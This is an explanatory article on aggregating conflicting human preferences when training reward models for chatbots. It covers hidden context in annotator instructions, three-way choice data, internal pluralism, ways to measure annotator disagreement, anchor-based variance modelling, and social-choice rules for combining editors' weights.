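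Instructions to annotators can also become hidden context. In the HH-RLHF dataset, some annotators chose the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get harmful answers from a chatbot. A model trained only on the harmlessness data scored the harmful answer higher for 3.7% of jailbreaks, but one trained on both kinds of data did so for 25.1%.

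Distributional preference learning instead gives each reply a range of possible scores. A wide range can reveal that a reply is good by one standard and bad by another. Judging replies by the low end of the range cut the rate to 13.4% in one version, though that version was slightly less accurate about helpfulness than the standard model. The method doesn't require a record of which instruction each annotator followed, but there must be a reason to be cautious about divisive replies. In the Pell Grant example, the same caution could make the chatbot less likely to mention the grants.

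### What three-way choices add

Pooled comparisons also don't show which preferences are held by the same person. Suppose half of one group ranks three drafts A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A, while in a second group all six possible rankings are equally common. Every pair splits 50:50 in both groups. But in the first group, everyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C, while in the second only a third of such people do. Asking people to pick the best of the three drafts would distinguish the groups, because nobody in the first would pick B, while a third of the second would.

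In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) study the correlated probit model, in which people's values for all the options jointly follow a bell-curve distribution. They prove that infinitely many patterns of correlation fit any set of two-way choice frequencies, but that only one fits best-of-three choice frequencies for every set of three options, apart from the usual freedom to shift or rescale the values. Nadis (2026), in *When it comes to predicting people's preferences*, describes the result as an advance on a line of models that the psychologist L. L. Thurstone began in 1927.

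The method can require many three-way rankings. For n options, the number grows roughly with n², and ten times the precision takes about 100 times as many. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that this number is close to the lowest possible.

In one simulation with strong correlations, the model had to predict which of two options a person preferred from that person's ranking of four others. A model trained on three-way choices was right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for one trained on pairs. On real ratings of films, jokes and sushi, the gain over a standard model without correlations was small, but including correlations still changed some decisions. For a two-item sushi menu, the standard model selected fatty tuna and ordinary tuna. The three-way model paired tuna with sea urchin, which divides people and tends to appeal to those who like tuna less. More people then found their favourite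 on the menu.

Three-way choices don't solve the Pell Grant problem. The bell-curve assumption already makes the majority in each pair favour the option with the higher average value, so it excludes cases in which a small group has very strong preferences. Komarova showed that without some such restriction, even the ranking of three options may be impossible to recover.

### Several standards in one person

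One person can produce the same contradictions as a group. Suppose an editor holds the three sets of weights in the first table as separate standards and picks whichever draft scores higher on at least two of them. The editor's choices would form a cycle even if the editor made no mistakes. The median condition fails because no single set of weights determines which draft is better.

In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) model people who judge an automated decision rule by several priorities. They show that Bradley–Terry and similar models are the special case in which two complications are absent.

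A priority may depend on how the rule treats other cases. For example, someone may want an emergency rule to save as many people as possible but also to avoid harming one group more than its share. A single comparison can't show whether a choice would be disproportionate, because that depends on all the rule's other choices. Flanigan and Si prove that the most strongly dependent priorities can't be detected from such comparisons, even by an observer who allows for them in advance. Weaker dependence can make choices look inconsistent, and an observer who ignores the dependence may infer the wrong rule.

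The other complication is indecision, which a forced choice can hide. A person choosing between saving 1,000 strangers and saving their mother may have strong reasons on both sides, while someone choosing between two trivial losses may have no reason to favour either. Flanigan and Si simulated people who dealt with conflict by choosing at random, leaning towards one option or following their most important priority. Each habit could lead to wrong inferences by an algorithm designed for a different one. Letting people report indecision considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences, since indecision often means the options are nearly tied. Flanigan and Si suggest asking people directly to describe their priorities about the whole rule.

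### Remedies and the data they need

A developer first needs to know whether annotators really disagree. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows that a 50:50 split in anonymous choices can come from random errors, two firmly opposed groups or widespread indecision. Asking the same annotators twice separates lasting disagreement from random errors and indecision. If two groups are firmly opposed, two annotators picked at random disagree half the time, but everyone repeats their own earlier answer. If everyone answers at random, each person's two answers also differ half the time. Letting annotators abstain shows how many are undecided. The developer needs both repeat answers and abstentions to measure error, opposition and indecision.

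If the data record who made each choice, the developer can fit separate weights for each person. The median condition then needs to hold only for each person separately, but every person must judge enough varied pairs. Pooling by group needs fewer choices per person, but everyone in a group must have the same weights. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes methods that infer hidden groups and fit a policy to each one. It also reports an argument that richer feedback is necessary because pairwise choices alone may not provide enough information for this.

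Shirali and colleagues examine what a developer can do when everyone must use the same system. Pairs of choices by the same user are enough for an approximate correction towards the average reward. With feedback from every type of user on each comparison, a method that trains the policy directly can find the best policy, but they prove that any such method must discard every comparison on which the types disagree. To use those comparisons, the developer has to train individual reward models, which takes more resources.

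Modeling each person separately still leaves open how to average their weights. Under the median condition, each person's choices reveal only the direction of their weights, not their overall size. For the editors with weights (1, 1.5), (1, 1.5) and (6, 1), the ratio of the average weights was 2. If the observer first rescales each editor's weights to add up to 1, that ratio falls to 1.23. The choices are the same in both cases, so the observer must decide how to compare the strength of different people's preferences.

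Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) use anchors to add a common scale in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. Their model gives each response an average value and a variance, which measures how much people differ about it. Pairwise choices can't determine either number, because the values could be shifted or rescaled without changing the predicted choices.

The extra data are two yes-or-no labels per response, recording whether its value reaches a low threshold and whether it reaches a high one. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. If 84% of people place a response above 0 and 50% place it above 1, fitting a bell curve gives an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If 69% place another response above 0 and 50% place it above 1, the average is still 1, but the standard deviation is 2. The two responses are equally good on average, but people disagree more about the second.

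The thresholds must mean the same thing to everyone. In the experiments, other reward models or AI judges supplied the labels and therefore the scale. On four datasets where annotators disagreed, the method improved reward models and the policies trained with them. It still couldn't distinguish the two versions of the Pell Grant example if both thresholds were below 2, because 20% of users would be above them whether those users gained 2 or 20. Asking people how much they would pay for the better response, as Whitfill and Slocum did, could record such differences if the answers are accurate.

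In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) treat how to combine people's preferences as a separate decision that someone has to make and justify. They start from estimates of each person's or group's weights and summarise a system by its impact, the average amount of each outcome that its choices add compared with flipping a coin. A person's gain is the sum, over all outcomes, of their weight on the outcome times the system's impact on it. Finding the best system for a given social goal then becomes a standard optimisation problem.

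The table applies four rules to the editors with weights (1, 1.5), (1, 1.5) and (6, 1), for one kind of pair, x = (1, −1). Gains are relative to a coin flip.

| Rule | How often A is published | Gain for each of the first two editors | Gain for the third editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0% | 0.25 | −2.5 |
| A randomly drawn editor decides | 33% | 0.08 | −0.83 |
| Highest total gain | 100% | −0.25 | 2.5 |
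| Highest total gain, with no one losing more than 0.1 | 70% | −0.1 | 1 |

The first two rules need only the direction of each editor's weights, so an observer who assumes only the median condition for each person could use them. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that rules of these two kinds give nobody a reason to misreport their preferences. The last two rules require a common scale for comparing gains and losses between people, and an editor could influence the result by exaggerating. They also require someone to decide how much each person's gain counts and, for the last rule, how large a loss is acceptable.
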